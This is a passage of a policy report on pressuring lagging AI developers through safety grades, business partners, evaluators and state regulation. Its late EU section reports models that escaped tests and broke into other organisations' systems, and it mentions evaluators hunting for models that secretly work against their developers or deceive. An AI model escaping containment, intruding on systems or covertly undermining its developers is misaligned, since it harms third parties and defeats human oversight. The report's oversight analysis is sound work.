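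Access to evidence probably matters most. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their models from theft, so the Future of Life Institute can't see this, and it has to assume that what they do disclose is true. SaferAI would give a developer with poor security and a detailed 20-page policy a higher score than one with excellent security described in two vague sentences. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't tell such companies apart without independent audits.

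The OECD may request non-public information, which could make its reports more reliable. But according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check only that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links work. They don't assess whether the answers are true. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing on the OECD's website is not an endorsement.

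A country that does badly in a mutual evaluation can't easily reject the standard, because its own government promised to meet it. AI companies never agreed to the Future of Life Institute's indicators. One indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A careful developer might reasonably oppose that call. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit the way it develops models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

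The institute does collect some evidence about results. Its "current harms" domain includes safety tests on the models themselves and a record of serious incidents. Meta got a D- in this domain, while Alibaba and Z.ai got a C-. For safety frameworks, Meta got a C- and the two Chinese companies, which have not published a framework, got a D-. The FATF would report this as a difference between technical compliance and effectiveness, but the index averages the two, so the overall grade does not show it.

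Averaging also hides very low grades in individual domains. If the Future of Life Institute capped the overall grade at one step above the lowest domain grade, as the Basel Committee normally does, Anthropic could get no higher than a C- overall because of its D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Meta, which got an F in that domain, could get no higher than a D-.

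### Meta, xAI and Z.ai since the Seoul summit

The closest thing AI developers have to an agreed standard is a set of promises many of them made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that have published one and name six signatories that haven't, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

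Twelve out of 18 is a good result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. But the promise didn't cause all twelve, since Anthropic, for one, had published its framework the year before.

Meta and xAI both signed at Seoul and had bad grades by the end of 2024. In October SaferAI called Meta's risk management "very weak" and gave xAI zero out of five, the lowest score of six companies (Chow, 2024, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*). In December Meta got an F in the first AI Safety Index (Tom's Guide, *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*).

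Meta published its framework in early February 2025, in time for the Paris summit and less than two months after it received the F. But Meta had promised the framework nine months earlier, so the grade is unlikely to be the main reason. In winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the framework relatively comprehensive but thought Meta had set the danger level that triggers safeguards too high, according to a Chinese site's copy of the findings, *FLI AI安全指数*.

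By summer 2026 Meta had a fuller second version, had answered the institute's survey, and had risen from sixth place to fourth. Reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership, and that change may explain the improvement better than the grades do. But Meta also declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, weakened its commitment to pause, and lost 29 points on the Transparency Index in one year.

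xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. It didn't. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's test results, although its framework promised to share them. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded limits in the draft. When the final framework came out in August, those limits were gone. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but outsiders had no way to rule it out, since xAI could rewrite its own standard whenever it liked.

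Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic added an exclusion to its security standard just before it had to meet the standard. The essay's author presumes that the company could not have met the old version. Anthropic could change its own standard, but a government on the grey list can't rewrite the FATF's Recommendations to fit what it is able to enforce.

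xAI did improve for a while. The winter 2025 reviewers credited it with a formal framework, some numerical thresholds and more information about how it assesses risk. Six months later its grade fell to an F. It was the first time since the index began that xAI had not answered the survey, and reviewers found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. They also cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including children.

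The institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, to its current harms domain, so the comparison with 2025 isn't exact. But the new indicators can't account for the whole fall, because xAI's governance grade also dropped from a C- to an F in a year.

Z.ai, based in Beijing, still has not published the framework it promised at Seoul, but it answered the survey, shared more about its risk assessments in 2025, and rose from an F in summer 2025 to a D- a year later. Its chief executive signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, which no leader of the other eight companies has done. The reviewers thought Z.ai's grade mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than its own efforts. DeepSeek, which never signed at Seoul and doesn't answer the survey, has received an F, a D and an F.

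### Criticism or the law?

Timing helps to separate these two causes. No law required a framework when Meta published its first one. The most likely reasons are its Seoul promise and the approaching summit, and criticism may have made it harder for Meta to miss the deadline. xAI published its final framework in August 2025, the month the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect, and it had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. xAI had been getting bad grades for ten months without producing a final version, so the law seems the better explanation.

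By 2026, nearly every change to a developer's safety framework could have been prompted by either low grades or new laws. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and some American states. But all except xAI also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which no law required. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it with a durable one.

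Chinese companies also do much of their safety work because the law requires it. They must file details of their algorithms with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch, and they can lose their licence if they don't. But China has no binding national rule on the extreme risks covered by the Seoul promises. That may be one reason Z.ai has an incident-response team but no published plan for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

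The best evidence that grading works on its own comes from the Transparency Index. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. On average, companies revealed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company graded in both editions revealed something. The researchers had asked for the information directly and told companies exactly what would count, so disclosing it took little effort.

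The effect didn't last. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted submitted a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Of the nine companies graded in both years, seven scored lower. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one.

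If that is right, a ranking can influence companies that care about being near the bottom. Rankings didn't influence xAI, which was last or joint last on two different scales 14 months apart. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that a company's openness depends mostly on its own priorities rather than on incentives shared by the industry. A low grade may do a company too little harm to change its behavior. A grey-listed country's banks face slower and more expensive payments, but nobody has shown that xAI lost a customer or an investor because of its F.

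### Is there anything to measure?

A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital ratio with the 8% minimum, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. Nobody can put a number on how safe certain safeguards make a model, or how much worse a missing test makes it. A developer with a bad grade can therefore reply that the graders have different opinions, which is partly true.

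Graders sometimes rank the same companies differently. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a separate one-person project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Google DeepMind also scores higher than Meta in the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI rewards explicit written commitments, while the other two also count things like published safety research. In December 2025, Stanford HAI said that xAI shared nothing about its models' risks, while the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with saying more about how it assessed them.

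Developers haven't produced a measure of their own either. SaferAI looked for a stated limit on how much risk each company would accept, such as a maximum chance of a given number of deaths. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Even a company that copied the best current practice on every risk-analysis criterion would score only 28% in that area.

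But the objection is weaker than it seems. The capital ratio is an agreed measure of a bank's capital, not of its safety, and Credit Suisse had a good ratio when it collapsed. The FATF has no measure of money laundering, but it still lists countries because evaluators can often recognise a serious weakness without knowing how much crime it causes. Picking out laggards also requires less precision than ranking everyone. The three AI graders disagree about the order in the middle, but their latest scores all put xAI below the same four American rivals.

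Outsiders can already check several things without a theory of AI risk:

| What to check | A question with a clear answer | Position in the 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Has the company published a safety framework? | Five of nine have |
| Testing before release | Did it publish results for the dangers its framework names? | xAI gave no data on whether its model could do AI research |
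| Outside access | Who tested the model, who paid them, and could they publish? | Almost no company had a truly independent review |
| Incident reports | How many days passed between the discovery of an incident and the report? | OpenAI told the institute that no written policy requires it to notify any outside body |

A grader can settle most of these questions in an afternoon. For example, they could confirm that Grok 4's model card was missing without judging the model itself. Such checks would also let a grader set a simple minimum, such as publishing test results on the day of release, and name only the companies that fail to meet it.

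They still leave gaps. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after its staff had used the model widely for some time, so a check made on the release date would miss any earlier harm. A human uplift trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help, and no company in the index had run one on its flagship model. Incident reports, like crime statistics, can mislead, because a company that reports ten incidents may be more honest than one that reports none. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, but didn't say which companies had shared what.

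### Writing for the grader

Companies can also raise their grades by improving their documents, much as some grey-listed governments pass laws they barely enforce. SaferAI publishes its criteria, its reasoning and a suggestion for every score, which is fair to the companies but also shows them what to write. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best provision on each criterion from any rival's framework would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. A lawyer could draft most of those provisions without consulting an engineer. Stelling and colleagues also warn that public grading may encourage commitments made mainly for reputation.

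The Transparency Index rewards this kind of effort too. Companies that wrote their own reports and spent more time with the researchers scored considerably higher. The AI Safety Index gave some credit to companies that had no framework but had signed safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic.

Between summer 2025 and summer 2026, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C to B-, OpenAI's from C to C+, Google DeepMind's from D+ to C and Meta's from D+ to C-, even though all four companies weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. Their frameworks had become longer and more detailed, and the experts evidently gave that more weight than the lost commitments, although one of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

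A grader could reduce this problem by giving no credit for a promise until the company has kept it. Meta's current framework, for example, commits it to publishing a description of how its models should behave, followed by test results showing whether they do. Meta had published neither by June 2026. A grader that waited for both would give Meta a reason to finish the work, and could withdraw the credit if Meta stopped publishing them.

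## Could AI companies and their business partners penalise a developer that lags?

Several kinds of business partner could penalise a lagging AI developer, but none is known to have cut one off for weak protection against catastrophic risks. A cloud provider or chip maker could slow a laggard badly by refusing to serve it, but the largest developers own much of their hardware or have suppliers among their shareholders. Suppliers also have no general duty to ensure their customers' safety, whereas a New York bank must answer to regulators for the criminal money it handles. Experience in the nuclear and chemical industries suggests that companies can discipline one another when the discipline is backed by something stronger than reputation.

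### What each partner could withhold

Six kinds of business partner might press an AI developer as correspondent banks press banks in grey-listed countries, if they supply something it can't easily replace and have a reason to withhold it:

| Partner | What it could withhold | Could the laggard replace it? | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Computing power to train and run models | Only slowly, unless it has its own data centres | Fear of blame after a disaster |
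| Chip supplier | New chips | Hardly, for the most advanced ones | Weak, since it profits from every sale |
| Insurer | Cover against lawsuits | Yes, by paying claims itself | Strong, since it pays for the harm it insures |
| Investor | New money | Usually | Mixed, since speed may raise the value of its stake |
| Large customer | Revenue | Yes, if the developer has many customers | Its own data, legal risk and reputation |
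| App store | Easy access to phone users | Partly, through a website | Breaches of its own rules |

Suppose a cloud provider earns $1 billion a year in profit from a large developer. The provider thinks the developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost the provider $20 billion in lawsuits and lost business. The expected loss is $200 million a year, which is less than the profit, so the provider keeps the customer. A start-up with equally poor safeguards has a weaker model and only a 0.1% chance of causing the same disaster, but it earns the provider only $10 million a year. The expected loss is $20 million, so the provider drops it. Left to themselves, cloud providers would tend to cut off small developers and keep large ones, much as correspondent banks close small accounts first.

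Ownership further protects the large developers from being cut off. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power. A shareholder with a stake worth tens of billions of dollars would damage its own investment by cutting the developer off. Google also owns Google DeepMind and designs its own AI chips, while Meta and xAI run their own data centres. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the most advanced AI research took place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them.

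Nvidia, which supplies most of the advanced chips, has also invested in several of its customers, but it has less control over a customer than a cloud provider does. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a cloud provider can end access at any time. A chip maker can't take back the chips it has sold, so a laggard with a full data centre could go on training models with them.

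Insurers have the clearest financial reason to care about safety, but a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay most claims without insurance. An insurer that can't judge a risk may also refuse to cover that whole class of risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. A blanket exclusion applies equally to careful and careless developers, so it gives none of them a reason to improve.

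Investors have not punished xAI, the lowest-graded of the large American developers. It announced in January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion, while regulators in several countries were questioning it about sexual images people had made with Grok. Customers are more likely to leave over leaked data or unreliable answers, which hurt them directly, than over the chance that a stranger will use the model to build a weapon.

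That same month, three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove the Grok app from their stores, and neither did. But in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, both companies removed the app of Parler, a small social network, over violent posts, and Amazon stopped hosting the site. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it found another host. Apple let the app back that spring, after Parler agreed to moderate posts more strictly. So business partners can make a company change, at least when it is small, its failure is public and several of them act at about the same time.

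### Checks by cloud providers

Egan and Heim propose that the US government give cloud providers duties modelled on those of banks. Providers would have to verify the identity of any customer that uses enough computing power to train a frontier model. They would also have to keep records, report customers that fit a high-risk profile set by the government, and refuse service when the government told them to. Providers could measure a customer's use from its bill, because they already charge by the chip-hour.

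Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The training run takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ that President Biden's October 2023 executive order set for most models. With 40,000 chips, the developer would cross the threshold after about 72 days. But it could split a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among four providers, and each would see only a quarter of the total. Partly for this reason, Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate, and they ask the government to explain what competition law lets providers share.

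Heim and colleagues go further and say a provider could protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and sometimes enforce the rules, for example by refusing to run a model whose developer lacks a required licence. They think providers can probably tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model, and estimate how much computing power the training uses, without reading the customer's code or data.

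Providers can't yet use the same information to check what data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. They can therefore identify which customers are training powerful models, but not which of those customers are careless. Before a provider could treat a laggard differently, someone else would have to judge each developer's safeguards, as FATF evaluators do for countries.

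The rules would also be harder to enforce on a developer that owns its data centres, because the company would be monitoring itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules even to computing power that a company calls internal, and Egan and Heim suggest that technology companies might have to keep the same records on themselves. Google's cloud division would then be monitoring Google DeepMind, and would have little reason to report it or switch off its chips.

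The American government began writing rules on customer checks, mainly for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 before they were finished. A provider can still make safety a condition of its contracts. But it would bear the cost of refusing a customer, and a competitor could take the business.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. To join, a company must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a fund for independent safety research and an arrangement for members to share information. Felstead notes that the companies have made few details of the sharing arrangement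 public.

These terms don't put much pressure on laggards. The Forum publishes neither grades for its members nor a schedule of penalties. Meta belongs to it despite getting a D+ in the latest AI Safety Index. xAI is not a member, so the Forum can't threaten to expel it.

Expelling a developer from the Forum could make everyone less safe. The developer would mainly lose access to warnings about new threats and weaknesses in models, so it might fail to fix a weakness that other members had already found. The Forum could instead withhold something that matters to the company but not to the public, such as a vote or a seat on the Forum's board.

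### Evaluators inside the companies

A newer idea is to let outsiders work inside an AI company with much the same access as its staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. A few days later, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked every frontier developer to take part, and said evaluators should control what they write, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

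The first team at Anthropic came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public.

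Its other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also works with Anthropic to sell Claude to businesses, so it may not meet the condition about other business ties.

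OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.
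- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The main complaint is that these teams have too little access. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four teams seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects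 to deepen the arrangements.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. He quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The FATF can't force a government to tell the truth either, but the government doesn't choose its own evaluators, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI do.

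On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a looser promise by signing a White House accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as part of a self-regulatory framework. The companies agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but they don't have to give it the access an employee would have. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only developers that had announced embedded teams by the end of November 2026, although the heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support the idea, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

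A developer that refuses faces no penalty that an outsider can measure. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the steps in the accord are voluntary. OpenAI has faced criticism for giving its evaluators less access than Altman promised, but no supplier or customer is known to have left over it. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but the suit concerns incidents in which the state says the company lost control of its models.

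Altman's quick promise shows that one leading developer can influence another, but it is poor evidence about laggards because Anthropic and OpenAI already had the two best grades in the AI Safety Index. Evaluators could put more pressure on laggards if their reports affected business decisions. For example, a cloud provider that can't judge a developer's safeguards itself could refuse to sign a large contract until an independent evaluator had published a report on them.

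### Nuclear plants and chemical factories

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees describes its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant, then gives it a confidential grade. At a private meeting, INPO's head shows the chief executives how every plant has done, so the executive with the worst plant has to face the others. The executives care about each other's plants because an accident at one could turn the public and the government against all of them.

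The executives also have money at stake. Under American law, if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers, every reactor's owner must contribute, and the maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.

INPO repeatedly criticised Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, during the 1980s, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate and that its senior managers were at fault. The president and the chairman both left within months, and the plant reopened in 1989 under new management. Peer pressure had failed for years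 until the regulator closed the plant, but it then helped to remove executives whom a regulator might have found hard to remove.

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s. INPO was not solely responsible, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

The American chemical industry tried a gentler approach after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. Its trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, under which members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. In the early years, however, no outsider checked whether they did, and the association expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

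King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic emissions that factories must report to the government to compare members with other chemical companies, adjusting for each factory's size and the kind of chemicals it made. Members improved more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that joining raised a factory's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar factories outside the programme. A company with poor safeguards could use its membership to reassure the public without paying for improvements. The association later required outside certification.

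The Frontier Model Forum looks more like early Responsible Care than INPO, because it has no public grades or known penalties. But AI companies couldn't simply copy INPO. Nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so helping another plant didn't lose them customers, whereas OpenAI might gain customers if regulators closed Anthropic. Unlike nuclear utilities, AI developers also don't have to help pay for one another's disasters. And if grades were confidential, as INPO's are, cloud providers and investors wouldn't have the information they would need to penalise a laggard.

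### When refusing to deal is illegal

Competition law usually allows a company to choose its customers, but is much stricter when competitors agree to refuse a customer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on such agreements, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, without hearing a justification. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

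A joint refusal to deal with a competitor can fall into the first group, especially when the companies control something the competitor needs. The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum. If the forum's members agreed to deny xAI computing power, they would be cutting off a competitor while holding most of the market. They could argue that xAI was unsafe, but the Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to such arguments. In 1978 it rejected engineers' claim that they had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

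*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a similar problem in a scheme proposed by Alaga and Schuett in *Coordinated pausing*. Under the scheme, developers stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low. A formal agreement is much riskier because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict its competitors. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as commitments and penalties for breaking them, also help to prove that an agreement exists.

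The same reasoning probably applies to refusals to deal:

| Design | Do competitors agree with one another? | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider sets its own safety conditions | No | Low |
| Each provider reads the same public report and decides alone | No | Low |
| Each provider signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, whose finding triggers refusal | Arguably | Medium |
| Providers agree to refuse a named developer | Yes | High |
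| A law requires providers to refuse | No, they obey the law | Low |

Fair procedure reduces the risk too. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer, without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, largely for that reason. An AI standards body should therefore publish its criteria, tell a developer what it has done wrong, and let it respond and appeal.

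Even a weak lawsuit can deter companies, because a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses and defending a case takes years. In August 2024 the social network X sued a group of advertisers, accusing them of an illegal boycott. Within days, their trade association closed the disputed programme, saying it lacked the resources to continue. X is now part of the same business as xAI, so companies that act together against xAI should expect a lawsuit. Parler also sued Amazon, but a judge refused to order Amazon to restore its service, partly because Parler had little evidence that Amazon had conspired with anyone.

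American competition authorities have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and Felstead hopes that new guidance will cover AI safety. Such guidance would make companies less nervous about sharing information or using a common auditor, but it would not give anyone a reason to turn away a profitable customer.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a standards body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and can expel a firm that breaks its rules. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most firms that trade for the public to belong. Without a similar law for AI developers,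 a developer could ignore the new body's test results and release its model.

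## Could states penalise a lagging AI developer, or the country that shelters it?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine a developer that breaks its rules on AI models, or take the model off the European market, though it did not appear to have done either by early December. Nobody can yet penalise a country for sheltering a careless developer. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and other governments would do themselves serious harm by shutting either country out.

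### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a body modelled partly on the FATF. Their International AI Organization would judge governments, and each government would deal with its own companies. The scheme has six steps:

1. A few governments agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI and set up the organisation. Others can join later.
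2. Each member writes the standards into its own law and tells a regulator to enforce them. The regulator might, for example, license every model that takes more than 10²⁴ operations to train.
3. The organisation examines each country's law and whether the regulator gets results, much as the FATF rates technical compliance and effectiveness. It certifies the countries that pass.
4. Members ban imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified countries.
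5. Members also stop selling those countries what AI developers need, such as advanced chips.
6. Members must write both bans into their own law or lose their certificates.

The "basic version" of the scheme leaves out the last step and lets each member decide for itself whether to restrict trade (Harack 2024, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*).

American regulators already do something similar with airlines, as Trager and colleagues point out. The Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to the international standard, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its government does not. A careful airline can therefore lose access because its government supervises poorly, as a sound bank can under the American law of 1991.

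### Why the last step matters

Trade bans are hard to sustain because each country would rather let the others bear the cost. Suppose a member loses $1 billion a year by refusing to trade with uncertified countries. Its own ban puts little pressure on them, so it is tempted to drop the ban and leave enforcement to the other members, which fails if they all do the same.

Under the last step, a member that drops its ban also loses its certificate, and the other members must then stop trading with it. If it would lose $10 billion a year of trade with them, it will keep the ban. The members could still change the rule, but only together. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem, because avoiding enforcement now takes more cooperation than enforcing.

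The FATF has a mild form of this rule. Under its Recommendation 19, countries should make their banks apply enhanced due diligence when the FATF calls for it, and evaluators mark down countries that don't.

The rule can also make the scheme collapse faster. Suppose $7 billion of the member's $10 billion is trade with the United States, and the United States leaves. If the member stays, it must now give up its American trade, so staying costs it $8 billion a year. Leaving costs it only the $3 billion of trade with the remaining members, so it leaves too. With these figures, the member would follow any country that accounts for more than $4.5 billion of its trade. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

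They also cite a 2022 study that found that treaties enforced through trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging, but governments may attach trade penalties mainly to agreements they already want to keep.

### Would the United States and China join?

The FATF usually lists countries that depend on its members' banks more than its members depend on those countries, but in AI the countries that most need to meet the standard are also the ones other states would find hardest to do without.

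The American government is against the idea. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's name for AI. The United States also has less to gain from the scheme than other countries, because it can already restrict chip exports on its own. If it joined, a foreign body could declare American regulation inadequate, and other members would have to stop buying from American developers.

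China would have more reason to join if a certificate brought it better chips. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips, although it has licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200. But Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate would be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, because the present restrictions also have other motives. China could open its regulator to foreign examination, pass, and still not get the chips. It also has less to lose by staying out if the United States is already withholding many of them.

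The two governments cooperate a little. Before a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would discuss how to test advanced models and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These talks are far from certification, but the scheme's first step requires agreement on what makes a good test. The EU has also renewed its push for a global agreement since the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report in which the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said this would take time.

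Other countries could start without the two, but few are ready. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions identified were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires developers to evaluate their models. Most would have to pass such a law before they could reasonably demand one from other countries.

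A group of this kind could still discourage new havens. Suppose a developer thinks of moving its headquarters and data centres to a small country that promises to leave it alone. If it would lose customers in Europe, Japan and Canada by moving, it might stay. The small country would also be easier to pressure than the United States or China, because it would depend on imported chips and foreign customers.

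### The EU's powers over a company

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) says in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model even before its release.

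The Commission normally begins by asking questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers about safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. If the answers are not good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

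In September a Commission spokesman went further and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The statement concerned incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

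On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that a formal investigation was a possible next step. Uuk reports that several civil society groups have since urged the Commission to go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

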